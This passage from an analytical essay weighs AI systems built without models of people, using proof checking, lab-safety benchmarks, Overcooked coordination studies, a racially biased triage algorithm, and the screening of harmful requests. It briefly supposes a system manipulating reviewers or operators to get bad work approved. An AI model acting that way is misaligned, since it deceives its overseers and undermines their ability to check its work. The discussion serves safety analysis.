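The checker also makes it possible to review proofs too long for anyone to check line by line, such as the Riemann hypothesis proof. A mathematician who trusts the checker only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what she thinks they mean. If she later finds a mistake in a definition, she can withdraw the result, and probably nobody will have been hurt.

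This makes blindness easier to tolerate, but it also weakens the case for building a blind system. The main argument for withholding human models was that a system could use them to win reviewers' approval for bad work. A proof checker has no preferences to exploit, so modeling people gives a system little advantage in getting bad work past it. Blindness might still protect the developers from manipulation through other channels, such as the system's messages to its operators.

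Software verification has the same advantages, but more can go wrong in stating what the program must do. Suppose a bank wants a program with a proof that no account ever falls below zero. A program that refuses every withdrawal meets this requirement. A system blind to people would have no reason to suspect that customers want their money, so somebody has to add the requirement that valid withdrawals succeed. The system can do without knowledge of people because the person who writes the specification supplies it. That specification might take a page for a payment program but a book for a program that controls a hospital ward, and the people writing the book would still forget things.

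### Running a laboratory

A blind system could endanger people in a laboratory, even though much of the work there also looks well suited to it. A chemist can define the goal of a synthesis by yield and purity, which instruments can measure, but neither measurement falls when someone in the room breathes the fumes.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 AI models recognise such dangers, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored above 70%. They did better when the question described a particular unsafe action and asked them to predict its consequences, with a top score of 85.85%. This suggests that noticing a danger was harder for them than reasoning about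 one already pointed out.

In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o warned about flammable vapours, open containers and faulty temperature control, connecting all three with fire. It left out burns from hot containers and illness from breathing the vapour, although it had certainly learned that solvents are bad for the lungs. A system without any model of bodies would lack even that knowledge.

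The scores depend partly on how much a model writes. GPT-4o mini had the highest score for listing hazards, 67.85%, but it also listed more of them, which gave it more chances to match the experts' answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini.

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test from a robot's point of view. They designed 164 tasks set at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and gave the models pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. A model had to identify what was unsafe, explain what might go wrong and write a plan. For the most dangerous tasks, the correct plan was to refuse.

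People with relevant training scored 87.3 out of 100 for safety. The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 53.7. In the two most dangerous classes of task, the trained people underestimated the danger 5.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for GPT-5.2. If those rates held for the 20 dangerous designs in the earlier example, the trained people would let through about one and GPT-5.2 six or seven.

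Stronger models have come out since both tests, and they may do better. But every model tested had learned from human text, so a system blind to people would probably do worse than they did. Some failures had little to do with people, however. The models focused too much on solid, high-contrast objects and overlooked transparent glassware, which even a system blind to people could learn to detect.

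Sun and colleagues also found that safety got much worse when they removed the written safety rules from the models' instructions. Such rules suit a laboratory because its dangers are well documented. Some of the best rules don't require the machine to detect a person. For example, an interlock that cuts the power whenever a cabinet door opens protects whoever opened it.

The work could sensibly be divided so that a system blind to people proposes a synthesis, a chemist reviews it, and a robot carries it out in a sealed cabinet. The remaining danger would come from whatever leaves the cabinet, such as the waste and the product. If the robot moved around an open laboratory, its safety would depend on what the staff did next, and no chemist could approve each movement in advance.

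### Working beside people

Much of the evidence about systems that train without people and then have to work with them comes from Overcooked, a video game set in a shared kitchen. In the research version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a joint score.

Rohin Shah, who made the case for accepting human models, co-wrote *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) with Carroll and other colleagues. They trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with other AI agents, and another kind with a simple imitation of human players, built from a dozen or so recorded games in each kitchen. They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one kind of agent.

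The agents that had trained with the imitation earned significantly more overall. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The agents without human data tended to stick to their own way of playing. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and they kept colliding with the person until she gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and the agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while she filled the other.

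Yet training without people had produced superb players of Go. Carroll and colleagues explained the difference with two simple games. In a contest, an opponent's unexpected move is often a mistake that helps the agent, so it might choose a branch expecting 3 points and get 7. When the players share a score, a partner's unexpected move can hurt them both, and the agent might choose a branch expecting 8 points and get 1. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore weak evidence that a blind system could cooperate with anyone.

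But Carroll and colleagues admitted that the agents, each trained in a single kitchen, might instead have failed because they had met too few situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later concluded that this lack of variety explains most of the failures in the game. They therefore considered the original Overcooked a poor test of coordination and built a harder version in which meeting every situation isn't enough to succeed.

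In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had hoped to run. Their agent still trained only by playing with itself, but in kitchens from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ of them. Eighty people then played with it and several other agents in one of two kitchens that it had not trained in.

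The new agent scored higher than one that had trained in the test kitchen with a variety of AI partners, but lower than the best specialist. It collided with people least often, and they found it the least frustrating partner. So an agent can learn to get out of people's way without training on human data. Jha and colleagues suspected that it scored below the best specialist partly because it also adapted to people who were playing badly.

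In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied AI partners in varied kitchens. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. When 73 people played with this agent and five others, it scored highest.

This is encouraging for developers who want to do without human data, but not for those who want a system blind to people. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance and developed an internal estimate of its partner's skill, which loosely matched the experience that human players reported. In one situation, it put its onion in a different pot when its AI partner was less well trained. Nobody had given the agent any information about people. It had learned to model its partners because this helped it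 cook, and the model carried over to humans. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction training, performance with unfamiliar AI partners dropped.

The agent's model was crude, and nothing suggests that it represented anyone's beliefs, but it fits the definition of an implicit human model. A home robot that had to cooperate with a family for months would gain much more from a better model.

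None of the agents that people played with in these two later studies had trained on human data, so the studies don't show that such data is useless. The game also leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen dangerous. A collision causes a delay of a second or two instead of a scalded arm, and both cooks nearly always want the same soup. When they don't, an agent that is blind to preferences can do damage even in the game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that ignored its human partner's attempt to make tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

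### Deciding which patients get extra help

Medical triage is dangerous to give to a system that is blind to people, because the goal of triage is itself about people. Developers can replace that goal with a number that doesn't measure health, and a widely used American algorithm shows what can go wrong when they do.

Health systems used the algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. It gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th. The algorithm specifically excluded race, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

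*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

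The problem came from the algorithm's goal, which was to predict how much a patient's care would cost as a substitute for how ill she was. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them for the same level of need. For example, if patients in one group receive 80% as much care for the same illnesses, they have to be 25% sicker than everyone else to reach the same cost, and so the same place in the ranking, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

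Excluding race did not prevent this, because the costs already reflected race. In a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss the general problem with "fairness through unawareness", the practice of removing sensitive data and hoping that the result is fair. An algorithm that advises judges on parole might ignore ethnic origin but use the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing. Developers then have to choose between keeping biased data and removing nearly everything.

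The omission also made the harm harder to find. By some measures of accuracy, cost looked like a good substitute for health, so the algorithm could have passed an ordinary check. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients who identified as Black or White, which required information the algorithm lacked. An informed reviewer of a blind system would similarly need good data about the people affected, even if the system had none.

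Doctors' review gave only limited protection, because it didn't cover patients below the 55th percentile. A reviewer who sees only the cases a system selects can find those it wrongly included, but not those it wrongly left out. These omissions are also hard to undo, because later treatment can't make up for a year in which a patient's diabetes went untreated.

The remedy was to give the algorithm more knowledge about patients. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers trained a new version on measures of health. The original missed almost 50,000 of Black patients' chronic conditions, and the new version missed fewer than 8,000.

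Obermeyer and colleagues studied only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that other versions may behave differently. The algorithm also had a model of people, since it predicted patients' costs in detail, so it wasn't blind in that sense. But the designers of a blind system would be especially likely to make the same mistake. They would have to look for goals that don't mention people, and costs, bed-days and waiting times look impersonal even though they partly reflect how people have treated one another.

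### Requests that a blind system cannot refuse

So far, the people giving the system its tasks have meant well. Now suppose someone gives a blind system a list of numbered points and the lines between them, and asks for the smallest set of lines whose removal would split the network in two. The answer could help an engineer decide which power cables to reinforce, or a saboteur decide which to cut. The system can't tell them apart, because its world model doesn't include saboteurs or anyone who depends on electricity.

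Even a task in pure mathematics can be dangerous. A request to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number might be an exercise, or the number might protect a bank's messages, and a system without a model of people may be unable to tell which. The software that Urbina and colleagues redirected towards chemical weapons also had no mechanism for refusing a harmful use.

A model of people would not always help. The list of points and lines contains no clue to anyone's intentions, and a saboteur can lie if the system asks what the answer is for. A model of people helps more when the request reveals its purpose. Anyone who knows what a coroner does would be suspicious of a request for a poison that a coroner would miss. But a blind system couldn't interpret that request, so the poisoner would first have to restate it in chemical terms. Translating a task into a form that a blind system can handle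 therefore also removes the evidence of what the task is for.

Someone else has to refuse harmful requests. The owners could restrict access to people they trust, or use a separate system that models people to screen requests. To keep the designer blind to people, the screening system would have to forward only the requests it approved, without comments.

Screening is difficult because malicious requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and the screening system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would stop 90 malicious requests and miss 10. It would also flag 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be malicious. People would have to examine about 10,000 requests to find those 90, and they would need to know enough about the subject to recognise them. The 10 missed requests might do no harm in mathematics,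 where few answers are dangerous, but in drug design even one could be enough to cause harm.

Some harm doesn't require malice. Hubinger worried about inventions that would make advanced AI easier to build but no safer. A faster chip could be one, and each request for it could come from an honest company with an ordinary commercial reason. Neither the blind system nor a screener looking for bad intentions would have grounds to refuse.

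Screening also doesn't protect anyone from the system's owners. An AI that understood and cared about people might refuse to help a small group seize power, although its owners could try to train that refusal away. A blind system would treat the same plan as a series of engineering problems. Restricting access to a few people reduces the number of potential attackers, but it makes everyone else depend more on the intentions of those few.
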